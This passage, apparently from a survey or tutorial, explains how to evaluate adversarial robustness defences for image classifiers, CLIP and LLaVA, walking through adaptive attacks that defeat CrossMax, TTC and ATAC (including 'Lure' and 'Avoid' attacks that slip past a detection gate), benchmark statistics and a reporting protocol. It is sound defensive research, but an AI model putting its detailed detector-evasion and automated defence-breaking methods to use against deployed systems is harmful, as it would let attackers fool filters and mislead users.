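The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds noise to each. It then takes a separate prediction from each of several layers of the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax shifts the scores so that the highest is zero, first within each layer and then within each class, and returns the third-highest score for each class. This is meant to stop an attacker who fools only one or two layers from changing the result.

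There were decent reasons to believe the defence worked. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack, and the reported robustness was high but not implausible. They had also run an attack that started from a blank image and targeted a class such as "cat", with no limit on how much the image could change. The result had cat-like features, which suggested that gradients could pass through the defence, at least for large changes. Adversarially trained models often produce recognisable images under the same kind of attack.

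Two tests that take little compute still showed signs of a problem. The direct test of the attack, with the rebuilt last layer, had a pass rate of just 60% when Zhang and colleagues ran it with the original evaluation code. They also plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one towards an adversarial example and the other a random direction at right angles to it. PGD needs a slope it can follow, but with the full defence the loss surface was a mass of sharp spikes.

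To find the cause of the spikes, they then used the same random draw for every calculation. The surface became much smoother, though it still had a dip where an attack could get stuck. Most of the spikes therefore came from the randomness. Averaging over many draws also revealed the overall slope, though small spikes remained. This suggested using EoT as part of the remedy.

CrossMax was the other part of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five layers give the class "cat" rescaled scores of 0, −0.2, −0.5, −0.9 and −1.4. CrossMax returns the third highest, −0.5. Apart from the effect of the rescaling, the gradient comes only from that layer. If the attack pushes that layer's score below −0.9, a different layer takes third place and the gradient suddenly changes direction. A plain average of the five scores would be −0.6, and all five layers would contribute to its gradient at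 every step.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with an average, PGD reliably lowered the model's accuracy. CrossMax might have made the model robust, or it might only have hidden adversarial images from PGD. To find out, they tested the original defence on the images computed against the averaging version. Most of those images should have failed if CrossMax provided real robustness, but they worked better than images computed directly on the full defence.

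The table shows accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. Each PGD row adds one change to the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the full defence | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

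Plain PGD already beats AutoAttack here, although AutoAttack is normally much stronger. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their use of 500 steps, which help the search work despite the noise. Removing CrossMax from the computation causes the largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row also matters a great deal, because an evaluator who stopped after adding EoT would have reported more than twice the robust accuracy that remained after the final attack.

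A separate attack based on APGD reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. It used 100 random draws per step, since fewer made it clearly weaker and more did not consistently help. It started with three times the permitted budget of 8/255 and reduced this to the limit in stages, so that the search could find a promising direction before the limit applied. Combining the two attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. The two attacks were built separately and gave similar results, which is better evidence than either result alone, though a stronger attack could lower the figures again.

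The cat-like images did not guarantee robustness. Robust models often have gradients that people can interpret, but models that aren't robust can have them too. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also produced interpretable perturbations but turned out to have low robustness on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks made for TTC and ATAC

Xing and colleagues included a design for an adaptive attack in their paper on TTC. TTC adds a counterattack to any image that looks attacked, so the attacker has to predict what the counterattack will do. They approximate it by a single step from a random starting noise δ⁰:

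$$x+\delta^0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\big\|\phi(x+\delta^0)-\phi(x)\big\|$$

Here φ is CLIP's image encoder and η is the step size. The attacker classifies this altered image instead of x and runs PGD on the resulting loss. The expression already contains a gradient, so PGD needs the gradient of a gradient. This takes more computation, but standard software can do it. Xing and colleagues say this attack may break TTC but report no results. Su and Balogh later reported results for attacks of this kind.

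Su and Balogh tried two strategies against each defence. They call them Lure and Avoid, and they match the two routes past a gate. Against ATAC, the attacker also has to deal with a switch that has no gradient, because the correction is fully on when the consistency score τ exceeds 0.85 and fully off otherwise. The attack replaces it with a smooth switch:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40(\tau-0.85)}}$$

The attack multiplies ATAC's correction by g. At τ = 0.80 it applies about 12% of the correction, and at τ = 0.90 about 88%, so the gradient now shows which pixels would turn the correction on or off. With L(·) for the loss on the correct class, the attacker maximises one of these:

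$$\text{Lure: } L(\text{corrected embedding})+\lambda\tau\qquad\qquad\text{Avoid: } L(\text{original embedding})-\lambda\tau$$

The Lure attack searches for an image that ATAC will correct but that is still misclassified after the correction. The Avoid attack searches for an image that plain CLIP misclassifies, while keeping τ low enough that ATAC leaves the image unchanged. The versions for TTC work the same way but use TTC's own stability measure, which they average over 40 random draws because TTC adds noise. All the attacks used ten steps, a budget of 4/255 and λ = 1.

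| Dataset | TTC, unaware attack | TTC, Lure | TTC, Avoid | ATAC, unaware attack | ATAC, Lure | ATAC, Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Caltech256 | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 90.9% | 15.8% | 47.5% |
| Oxford Pets | 24.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 87.5% | 10.8% | 45.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 4.2% | 18.3% |
| EuroSAT | 13.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 66.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
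| DTD (textures) | 11.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 76.1% | 3.3% | 15.4% |
| Average | 16.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 79.7% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

The averages here are calculated from the paper's individual rows, because most of its printed averages don't match those rows. For example, the printed averages for ATAC are 76.7% under the unaware attack and 7.2% under Lure. The adaptive scores are all multiples of 1/240, so they probably come from 240 images per dataset, which is enough to establish drops of this size.

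TTC's score falls from only 16.5% to nearly zero under a ten-step adaptive attack. Some of that fall may come from a weaker version of the defence, because the description of the adaptive test gives TTC a counterattack limit of 2/255, half its limit in the main tests. But with scores this low, a better setting probably wouldn't make much difference.

Su and Balogh describe the 7.7% that ATAC keeps as nontrivial robustness. This has some merit, because on the same six datasets, TeCoA and PMG-AFT encoders fine-tuned at 4/255 averaged 6.8% and 7.6% under PGD, with clean accuracies of about 33% and 34%. ATAC's clean accuracy on those datasets is about 57%, so if 7.7% were the true figure, ATAC would be clearly better than both.

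However, those fine-tuned encoders are weak baselines because they were trained on the small images of Tiny-ImageNet. The FARE encoder of the same size that Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet kept 21.9% accuracy under attack at 4/255, though on a different set of 13 datasets. Also, an attack on TeCoA needs no special design, whereas the attack on ATAC was a first attempt, run for only ten steps.

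There are also signs that the attack could be stronger. Avoid is much less effective than Lure against ATAC. Su and Balogh attribute this to a conflict between Avoid's two goals, because raising the loss on the correct class tends to produce the consistent pattern that ATAC checks for. The weighting may also contribute. CLIP's similarities are multiplied by 100 before they enter the loss, so a gap of 0.2 between the right and wrong class adds about 20, while τ can never exceed 1. With λ = 1, the optimisation may therefore have given little weight to getting past the gate. A larger λ, more steps or a targeted loss would be worth trying.

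Su and Balogh also count the time needed for the attack in ATAC's favour. The attack took about 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC, compared with roughly 0.15 against TTC. The difference matters to someone evaluating the defence on thousands of images, but it would hardly discourage an attacker who needs one picture.

### Noise in front of LLaVA

Adding random noise to each image before LLaVA processes it is about the simplest test-time defence. Malik and colleagues tested it with the ordinary CLIP encoder, first against an attacker who didn't know about the noise. They then let the attacker use expectation over transformation (EoT), so that the ensemble attack averaged its loss over several noisy copies of each image, with a range of noise that covered the defence's. Even then, the noise raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust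 models, and clean performance hardly changed.

They offer an explanation based on CLIP's vectors. Without noise, the features of an attacked image have an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the clean original. As noise increases, this rises to 0.71. In their adversarially trained LLaVA, the similarity is already about 0.95 and noise barely changes it, so noise can contribute little there.

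The protection does not extend to what Malik and colleagues call fully white-box adaptive adversaries, so they present noise as a practical defence when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the system. This limit may seem odd, since averaging over the noise is the standard adaptive attack on a noise defence. One possible reason is that an attack with EoT can still be too weak. Zhang and colleagues' attack on a small classifier kept improving until it used about 100 draws per step. For LLaVA, 100 draws, 100 steps and five reference captions would mean 50,000 gradient calculations through a language model with seven billion parameters for a single image, so evaluators have a strong incentive to use fewer.

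The strength of the noise also matters. In Xing and colleagues' tests of zero-shot classification, random noise of up to 4/255 raised plain CLIP's robust accuracy only from 2.7% to 3.9% against attacks of 1/255. Against attacks of 4/255, accuracy was below 0.1% with or without the noise. The noise helped this little even though the attacker did not know about it. Malik and colleagues describe their own transformations as strong, so their result does not apply to noise that a viewer would barely notice.

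### Can language models break defences?

Weak evaluations survive partly because good adaptive attacks take expert time. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini and several co-authors released in 2025, measures whether language models can do the work instead. The model receives a published defence, including its code, and has to produce adversarial images that defeat it. Unlike most tests of programming skill, the benchmark uses a task that researchers in this field actually perform, so a model that scored well would be directly useful.

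In the first results, an agent built for the benchmark broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research projects. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Research code is often long and badly documented, so it can be hard to work out what a defence does, let alone which step blocks the gradient.

Language models have become much better at programming since these results from early 2025, so current systems can do at least this well. If such agents become reliable, a designer could run one with little effort before publishing a defence. A defence that survived many different automated attacks would then deserve more trust than one that survived its designer's own attempt. However, the agents could all miss the same weaknesses, and real attackers could use the agents too.

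### Is full knowledge a fair assumption?

An attacker can adapt to a defence without knowing every setting. Someone who suspects that a service uses ATAC but doesn't know its threshold or correction strength can average the gradient over several plausible values, just as EoT averages over noise. This weakens the case for testing against unaware attackers, which is that a company can keep its image processing private.

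An attacker does not always need to know that a defence exists. Anyone who can submit images and see the scores could run Square Attack, even if the service's internal workings are completely secret. The attack may take thousands of queries per image, so query limits are a real obstacle. However, those limits are part of the service's access rules and would also help protect an undefended model.

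If a defence draws new random noise for every image, an attacker with full knowledge of the defence knows how the noise is distributed but not which values will come up. In a fair adaptive test, the attacker therefore averages over draws instead of using the actual one. Not knowing the actual values gave "Ensemble everything everywhere" very little protection once the attacker averaged over enough draws.

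### Why one failed attack proves little

Many papers now include a section on adaptive attacks, which is an improvement. But an adaptive attack can fail because it is too weak, and designers usually conclude from the failure that the defence is robust. Each intermediate row in the table for "Ensemble everything everywhere" could have been the result reported in such a section. An honest evaluator who computed PGD through the full defence would have reported 54.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one who also bypassed CrossMax would have reported 32.6%. Similarly, ATAC looks more than three times as robust if Avoid is the only attack.

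Designers also have a conflict of interest when they test their own defences. After months of work, they have an incentive to stop attacking a defence once the results look good, whereas an outsider gains from finding an attack that works. Even a designer acting in good faith can miss a bug that makes an attack fail, because bugs are easier to notice when the result is disappointing.

Attackers can also overstate their success by mistake. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report claimed a larger success than the corrected one because their program ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output. After k stages, a pixel could have moved by k × 8/255 from the original, and the perturbations ended up as much as ten times too large. Fort, who had designed the defence, found the error.

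Yet that error was easy to settle once someone looked, because a successful attack produces an image that anyone can compare with the original and run through the defence. In their corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and checked them with a separate program that shared nothing with the attack. When an attack fails, there is nothing comparable to check. Researchers can at best publish the code and the trained model so that others can try attacks they did not think of.

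## How can defences with different clean accuracy be compared fairly?

Robust accuracy alone is not enough to rank defences, even when the attack is strong and targets the whole defended system. In Schlarmann and colleagues' averages over 13 datasets, FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ are almost equally robust at 4/255 (32.4% and 31.9%), but FARE⁴ is 7 points more accurate on clean images. FARE² is 12 points less robust than FARE⁴ but 6 points more accurate on clean images. Which FARE encoder is better depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do.

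A common shortcut is to average clean and robust accuracy. This gives 46.8% for FARE⁴ and 43.8% for FARE², so FARE⁴ appears better. But the average weights both scores equally, which only makes sense if half of all images are attacked or if errors under attack matter much more than ordinary errors. Adding the two scores gives the same ranking, because the sum is twice the mean. Malik and colleagues used such a mean to compare encoders in OpenFlamingo. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy is worse, because a model that gives the same answer for every image would get a perfect ratio.

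### The accuracy–robustness frontier

Plotting each model as a point, with clean accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other, is more informative. The accuracy–robustness frontier consists of the models that no other tested model beats on both. At 4/255, the frontier for the 13 datasets contains CLIP (73.1% clean, 0.0% robust), FARE² (67.0%, 20.5%) and FARE⁴ (61.1%, 32.4%). FARE⁴ beats both TeCoA encoders on both scores, so neither is on the frontier.

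Which defences lie on the frontier depends on the test data. On ImageNet, TeCoA² reaches 80.2% clean and 37.3% robust accuracy, beating CLIP and both FARE encoders on both scores. TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's labels, so this result matters mainly to someone whose images and classes resemble ImageNet's.

A defence can be on the frontier and still be worse than a random choice between two existing defences. For example, a new defence that scores 64% clean and 25% robust would join the frontier, because no encoder above beats it on both. But a user could toss a coin for each image and send it to FARE² or FARE⁴. The clean accuracy of this mixture is the average of the two, 64.05%. Its robust accuracy is at least 26.45%, the average of their robust accuracies, because any image that one encoder gets right under every permitted change stays right whenever the coin picks that encoder. The mixture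 therefore beats the new defence on both scores, provided that the toss comes after the attacker has chosen the image. A useful new defence should lie above the straight line between its neighbours on the plot.

Many defences have an adjustable setting, such as the threshold in the test-time counterattack (TTC), so they give a curve instead of a point. For defences that refuse to classify suspicious images, Carlini and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how many clean images the defence wrongly refuses and how many attacked images it catches at each threshold.

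### Matching clean accuracy

If two methods are both adjustable, an evaluator can tune them to the same clean accuracy and then compare their robustness. In the earlier comparison, TeCoA² and FARE⁴ had nearly the same clean accuracy. The small difference doesn't explain FARE⁴'s lead under attack, because FARE⁴ is also ahead on clean images.

The evaluator should choose the settings on separate images, since tuning on the test images makes the match look better than it is. Matching at more than one level of clean accuracy also helps, because one method may be better for users who can give up only two points and another for users who can give up ten.

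### Weighting by the share of attacked images

Someone who has to pick one model needs to weigh the two scores, and it is better to do this openly. If a share s of the images is attacked, a model with clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R has an expected accuracy of

$$A(s)=(1-s)\,C+s\,R$$

FARE² has an advantage of 67.0 − 61.1 = 5.9 points on clean images, and FARE⁴ has an advantage of 32.4 − 20.5 = 11.9 points on images attacked at 4/255. The two are equally good when these advantages balance:

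$$5.9\,(1-s)=11.9\,s\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad s=\frac{5.9}{5.9+11.9}\approx 0.33$$

FARE⁴ is therefore the better choice only if more than about a third of all images are attacked. The next table adds undefended CLIP and shows the expected accuracy for three different shares of attacked images.

| Share of images attacked | CLIP | FARE² | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| 25% | 54.8% | 55.4% | 53.9% |
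| 50% | 36.6% | 43.8% | 46.8% |

CLIP without any defence is the best of the three until about 23% of images are attacked. FARE² is best between 23% and 33%. Few ordinary services face attacks on that scale, so by this measure most of them would do better without either defence.

That conclusion assumes that every error costs the same. Misreading a holiday photograph is a nuisance, but an attacker who gets a banned image past a filter may do real damage. If an error on an attacked image costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the point at which FARE⁴ overtakes FARE² becomes

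$$s=\frac{5.9}{5.9+11.9\,c}$$

With c = 10 this is 4.7%, and the point at which FARE² overtakes CLIP falls to 2.9%. With c = 100 the two figures are 0.5% and 0.3%. Carlini and colleagues make the same argument without numbers, saying that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm.

The answer also depends on the attacker's budget. At 2/255, FARE⁴ is only 2.8 points more robust than FARE², so if errors on clean and attacked images count equally, it is the better choice only when more than 68% of images are attacked. All these figures use measured robust accuracy, which is an upper estimate. A stronger attack that hurt one encoder more than the other would change the share of attacked images at which FARE⁴ becomes the better choice.

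### What an average over datasets can hide

FARE⁴'s lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255, 32.4% to 31.9%, comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset. On clean PCAM images, both encoders score 50.0%, which is chance. Under attack, FARE⁴ scores 50.2% and TeCoA⁴ scores 44.0%.

A model that gives the same answer for every PCAM image scores about 50%, and no attack can lower that score. FARE⁴'s 50.2% is therefore not evidence that it resists attacks on medical images. Its score is slightly higher under attack than on clean images, probably because the robust test used only 1,000 images. Without PCAM, the robust averages become

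$$\text{FARE}^4:\ \frac{421.9-50.2}{12}\approx 31.0\%\qquad\qquad \text{TeCoA}^4:\ \frac{415.0-44.0}{12}\approx 30.9\%$$

Here 421.9 and 415.0 are the sums of the 13 robust scores. The remaining difference is less than a tenth of a point, so the two encoders are about equally robust on these datasets. FARE⁴ is still the better encoder, because its clean average without PCAM is 62.1%, compared with 54.6% for TeCoA⁴.

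PCAM also affects the choice between the two FARE encoders. FARE² scores only 17.2% on attacked PCAM images, which increases FARE⁴'s apparent advantage under attack. Without PCAM, that advantage falls from 11.9 to 10.2 points, and FARE²'s lead on clean inputs grows from 5.9 to 6.4. FARE⁴ then becomes the better choice when more than 38% of inputs are attacked, rather than 33%.

A single dataset can reverse a ranking. In tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with FARE⁴ averaged 14.2% on four question-answering datasets under the strongest attack at 8/255, while LLaVA with Sim-CLIP⁴ averaged 13.1%. FARE⁴ led only because of VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, where it scored 23.9% and Sim-CLIP⁴ scored 13.2%. On the other three datasets, Sim-CLIP⁴ averaged 13.1% and FARE⁴ averaged 11.0%.

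Publishing the score on every dataset is safer than dropping awkward ones, because an evaluator could choose which to drop after seeing the results. Each score should appear next to the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Readers can then see which scores are informative, and can average the scores from datasets that resemble their own images.

### What has to be equal or disclosed

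*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* compares a common way of ranking defences to claiming that one type of network is better than another because it scores 99% on MNIST while the other scores 95% on CIFAR. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show which network is better. Any of the following differences can make a comparison of multimodal defences misleading in the same way.

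| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Base model | A larger or better-trained encoder may have higher clean accuracy before anyone adds a defence. |
| Image resolution | Small text is easier to read at high resolution, but the attacker also has more pixels to change. |
| Training data | More attacked images, or images like those in the test, can raise both scores. |
| Perturbation budget | The budgets used in training and in testing both change the scores. |
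| Class prompts | Averaging several text templates for each class can give a different accuracy from using one. |
| Tuning data | Thresholds chosen on the test datasets make a defence look better than it is. |
| Inference cost | A user could spend the same computation on a larger model. |

Malik and colleagues set a good example by comparing encoders at the same image resolution. The undefended CLIP in their LLaVA model takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, but the original FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders were trained at 224 by 224. They therefore used the official code to retrain the most robust version of each method at the higher resolution, and warned that their results might differ from the published ones.

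This greatly changed how much clean performance FARE appeared to lose. In their tests, LLaVA scored 121.3 on clean COCO captions with CLIP and 108.7 with the retrained FARE⁴, a loss of 12.6 points. The published 224-pixel FARE⁴ scored 102.4 in the earlier paper. Comparing that score with 121.3 would have put the loss at 18.9 points, which is 50% larger.

The comparison is still not equal in every respect. AdvXLCLIP-L, the main robust encoder, matches FARE in size but was adversarially trained on web-scale data instead of ImageNet. Retraining it on ImageNet alone would defeat its purpose, so it is sensible to disclose the difference, as the paper does.

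A fixed limit on how much each pixel can change also gives the attacker more values to alter at higher resolutions. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, 2.25 times as many as one of 224 by 224. Croce and colleagues allow models of any resolution on RobustBench and apply the same limit to all of them, although they acknowledge that the attacker's options are then not fully comparable.

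Test-time defences have more settings to disclose. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong signal, then corrects the images that trigger it. The paper reports that average robust accuracy on 16 datasets rose from 1.0% to 52.3%. The disclosed settings include the test budget of 1/255, the single text template, the detection threshold of 1.93 for every dataset, and the 1,000 attacked ImageNet images used to set up the signal. The paper also reports speed gains of up to 5.7 times over other methods.

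These details reveal two possible advantages for the new method. First, its setup used attacked images from one of the 16 test datasets, made with the same kind of attack and the same budget as in the main test. Second, the competing defences kept their original settings, which may not suit a different encoder. It would be fairer to tune every method on the same separate set of images, with the same amount of effort. The threat model should also specify whether the attacker knows about the added signal, which the paper's threat model does not.

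### Scoring captions and answers

Free text has no single right answer, and each score used in place of accuracy has its own weakness. CIDEr, the usual score for captions, is not a percentage, and a fall from 120 to 60 may mean that half of the captions became nonsense or that all of them became vaguer. CIDEr can also miss a serious error. If an attack changes "a man holding a phone" to "a man holding a gun", most of the words still match the human captions.

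CIDEr scores should not be averaged with percentages. Schlarmann and colleagues did this in their summary of LLaVA's results, which combines two captioning scores (CIDEr) with two question-answering scores (percentages). At 4/255, FARE⁴ leads TeCoA⁴ in this summary by 26.3 to 24.0, but nearly all of that lead comes from captioning. On question answering alone, the averages are 20.7% and 20.5%. Malik and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the two kinds of task separately.

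A model can score above zero on visual question answering by guessing, because many questions have a likely answer that doesn't depend on the image. A model that ignored its images would keep this score under any attack on them, just as a model that always gives the same answer keeps its score on PCAM. An evaluator can measure the guessing score by asking the same questions about a blank image.

The floor can be high, because a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 score of 67 on a yes-or-no test where half of the correct answers are "yes". On POPE, the test of whether an object is present, LLaVA scored 84.5 with CLIP and 72.2 with TeCoA⁴. If POPE's answers are evenly split, this drop of 12 points on a 100-point scale is about two thirds of the distance between the CLIP score and this floor.

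In targeted attacks, Schlarmann and colleagues counted a success only when the answer contained the attacker's exact text. One target was "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." If the model had written only the first sentence, the attack would have counted as a failure, although a user might still have followed the advice. An answer that described the picture wrongly without repeating the target would also have counted as a failure. Malik and colleagues partly address this by reporting the CIDEr score of the attacked captions along with the success rate.

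A language model can judge whether an answer means the same as the correct one, but such judges make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on clean images and 20% under attack, the judge reports

$$0.95\times 70\%+0.10\times 30\%=69.5\%\qquad\qquad 0.95\times 20\%+0.10\times 80\%=27\%$$

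The clean score is almost right, but the robust score is 7 points too high, because most answers under attack are wrong, which gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions and count clean and attacked answers separately. The judge should also see the original image, or no image at all, since the attacked image might fool it too.

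### How large a difference could be chance?

Attacks on multimodal language models are slow, so evaluators often use only 500 images per dataset. If a model gets 30% of 500 images right, the usual 95% interval for its accuracy is

$$30\%\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times 0.70}{500}}\approx 30\%\pm 4\%$$

A different sample of 500 images could easily have given 27% or 33%. With 1,000 images the margin of error is 2.8 points, and reducing it to one point takes about 8,100 images.

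Repeating an attack with new random starting points shows how consistent the attack's results are, but not how much the robust accuracy depends on which images were tested. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on an ImageNet model with 25.31% robust accuracy, and the results had a standard deviation of only 0.01 points. The test used 5,000 images, so the margin of error from the choice of images is about 1.2 points.

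When two models are tested on separate samples, the uncertainty in both scores contributes to the uncertainty in their difference. Two models with accuracy near 30% on 500 images each would need to differ by almost 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. But evaluators normally test both models on the same images, so they can use a paired test, which is based only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

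Suppose defence A gets 150 of 500 attacked images right and defence B gets 165. They disagree on 35 images, of which A gets 10 right and B gets 25. If the defences were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would happen less than 2% of the time. So B is probably better, although it leads by only 3 percentage points. If they instead disagreed on 115 images, split 65 to 50 in B's favour, the lead would be the same, but equally good defences would differ by at least that much about 19% of the time.

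This is McNemar's test. It needs the result for each image, which papers rarely include, so evaluators should publish those results as a file. The test doesn't suit CIDEr or partial-credit scores, because they don't mark each answer as right or wrong. For these, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which draws 500 images at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models. After this is repeated a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval.

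Some published differences exceed the margin of error even without pairing. Adversarial instruction tuning raised the average question-answering score in Malik and colleagues' tests from 25.9% to 30.2% over four datasets of 500 images each. Treating the two tests as separate samples gives a margin of about 2.8 points, so the 4.3-point gain is unlikely to be chance. FARE⁴'s half-point lead over TeCoA⁴ could be chance, because its margin, calculated the same way, is about one point even with PCAM included.

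### A protocol for reporting a defence

The following steps would make most comparisons much easier to trust.

1. State the threat model, including the attacker's goal, budget and knowledge of the defence.
2. Use the same base model, resolution, class prompts and test images for every method. Disclose any difference that remains, especially in training data.
3. Tune every method on the same separate images, with similar effort.
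4. Include the undefended model. If the defence involves training, also include a model trained on the same data without attacks.
5. Attack the complete defended system with an attack designed for it, and continue until more effort no longer lowers the score.
6. Run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them.
7. Report clean accuracy, and robust accuracy at several budgets, for every dataset. Add the score of a constant answer or a blank image.
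8. Plot the frontier, compare methods at matched clean accuracy, and give the attack share at which the preferred model changes.
9. Give 95% intervals and use paired tests for differences between methods.
10. Report the time per image, and release the code, the trained weights, the attacked images and the result for each image.

The fifth step takes the most skill. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes it as a cycle in which the attacker designs a better loss, chooses how to optimise it, then does both again using what they learned from the last attempt.

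Averaging a defence's accuracy across attacks can overstate its robustness. Suppose a model classifies 40 of 100 images correctly under each of two attacks, but only 20 correctly under both. Its robust accuracy is then 20%, not 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count partly because it settles comparisons in which one defence does better against one attack and another defence does better against a different one.

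Releasing a defence's code does not guarantee that others can run it. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers on defences with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after spending a few hours on each. Outdated software and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

### How the protocol compares with existing rules

RobustBench, the leaderboard for image classifiers, already enforces several of these steps. As Croce and colleagues described it in 2021, the organisers run AutoAttack themselves, use fixed budgets, and test every ImageNet model on the same 5,000 images. The table marks models that used extra training data, because such data improves both clean and robust accuracy. If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the table shows that figure too. The organisers treat models as unverified if they cannot check the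 weights.

The organisers also look for signs that AutoAttack has failed. A warning appears if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. One defence that triggered this warning had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

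To make a standard test possible, RobustBench accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same image, and don't run an optimisation loop when classifying it. TTC would fail the last two conditions because it adds random noise and then runs several steps of PGD. The rules keep unreliable scores off the leaderboard, but they also exclude many of the test-time defences that most need an independent check. The organisers accept that this could bias research and say they will relax the rules once reliable tests exist.

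*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair objection to using the leaderboard's scores to predict how well real attacks would work. It is a weaker objection to measuring worst-case robustness, because an attacker who knows about the detector can search for images that evade it, as Su and Balogh did with their Avoid attack on ATAC.

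RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy at one budget and shows clean accuracy alongside. For multimodal models, the protocol adds the constant-answer score, the attack share, the paired tests and the rules for free text. It also covers defences that RobustBench excludes, but each of these needs a separately designed attack, so the results are less uniform.

Carlini and colleagues give advice that is closer to the protocol, and stricter in one respect. They see no justification for a threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defence, whereas the protocol allows a score against such an attacker as a labelled extra, but never as a replacement for the adaptive test. They also insist that new defences be compared with the corrected scores of old ones. If a later attack has reduced an earlier defence's score from 99% to 80%, a new defence has to beat 80%.

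They warn that no checklist can prove whether a defence works. They say a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on theirs, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all.

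## What changes when text, audio or several inputs can be attacked?

CLIP compares an image vector with a text vector, and an attacker can succeed by moving either one. Training the image encoder against attacks leaves the text encoder unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with TeCoA, accuracy under image attacks at 1/255 rose from 0.8% to 41.5%. Under attacks that replaced one word in the class text, it rose only from 13.7% to 15.8%. When the attacker could change both the image and the text, accuracy was 12.0%.

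How realistic a text attack is depends on the task. In zero-shot classification, the user normally writes the class texts, so an attacker would need access to the user's system to change them. Text attacks are more realistic in image search, where strangers write the captions, or when a model answers questions taken from someone else's document.

### Words have no small steps

An attacker can change a pixel value by one step out of 255, using a gradient to choose the direction. To attack text, they have to swap one word for another, so they search over candidate words instead of taking small steps. Zhou and colleagues used BERT-Attack, which finds the words that most affect the model's output and uses a language model to generate plausible substitutes. It then keeps the substitute that moves the text's vector furthest. They allowed one replacement, chosen from ten candidates.

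A text budget is also harder to interpret than an image budget. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a change of 4/255, but replacing one word can turn "a photo of a cat" into "a photo of a dog", and a model should then stop matching the text to the cat. Zhou and colleagues say that most replacements fell on the class name, so some of the failures they counted may have been correct responses. Counting letters instead of words doesn't solve the problem, since one extra letter turns "cat" into "cart".

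The same one-word attack did far more damage when there were more classes. CLIP kept 90% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 60% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 33% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and 23% on ImageNet (1,000 classes). This is probably because the text embeddings of similar classes lie close together, so a smaller shift can change the answer.

### How a joint attack chooses both changes

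Let u be the image's vector, and let w be the vector of the cat text minus that of the dog text, with all vectors scaled to length 1. The cat's lead is then u · w. Suppose the attacker moves u by a and w by b. If we ignore the small effect of rescaling, the new lead is

$$(u+a)\cdot(w+b)=u\cdot w+a\cdot w+u\cdot b+a\cdot b$$

The last term exists only when both inputs change. In an invented example, the original lead is 0.030, the image change removes 0.012 and the word change removes 0.010. Those two reductions alone would leave a lead of 0.008. But if the attacker picks the word first and then searches for the image change that works best against the new text, the last term might be −0.015. The lead then falls to −0.007, so the dog scores higher.

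If the attacker chooses the two changes separately, the last term can be positive or negative, so it may help the defender. This seems to have happened in Zhou and colleagues' main tests, which computed the image attack against the original text and then added the word change. On CIFAR-10, undefended CLIP scored 9.3% under the image attack alone and 11.7% under both. An attacker who may change both inputs can always leave the text alone, so accuracy under the strongest attack on both cannot be above 9.3%.

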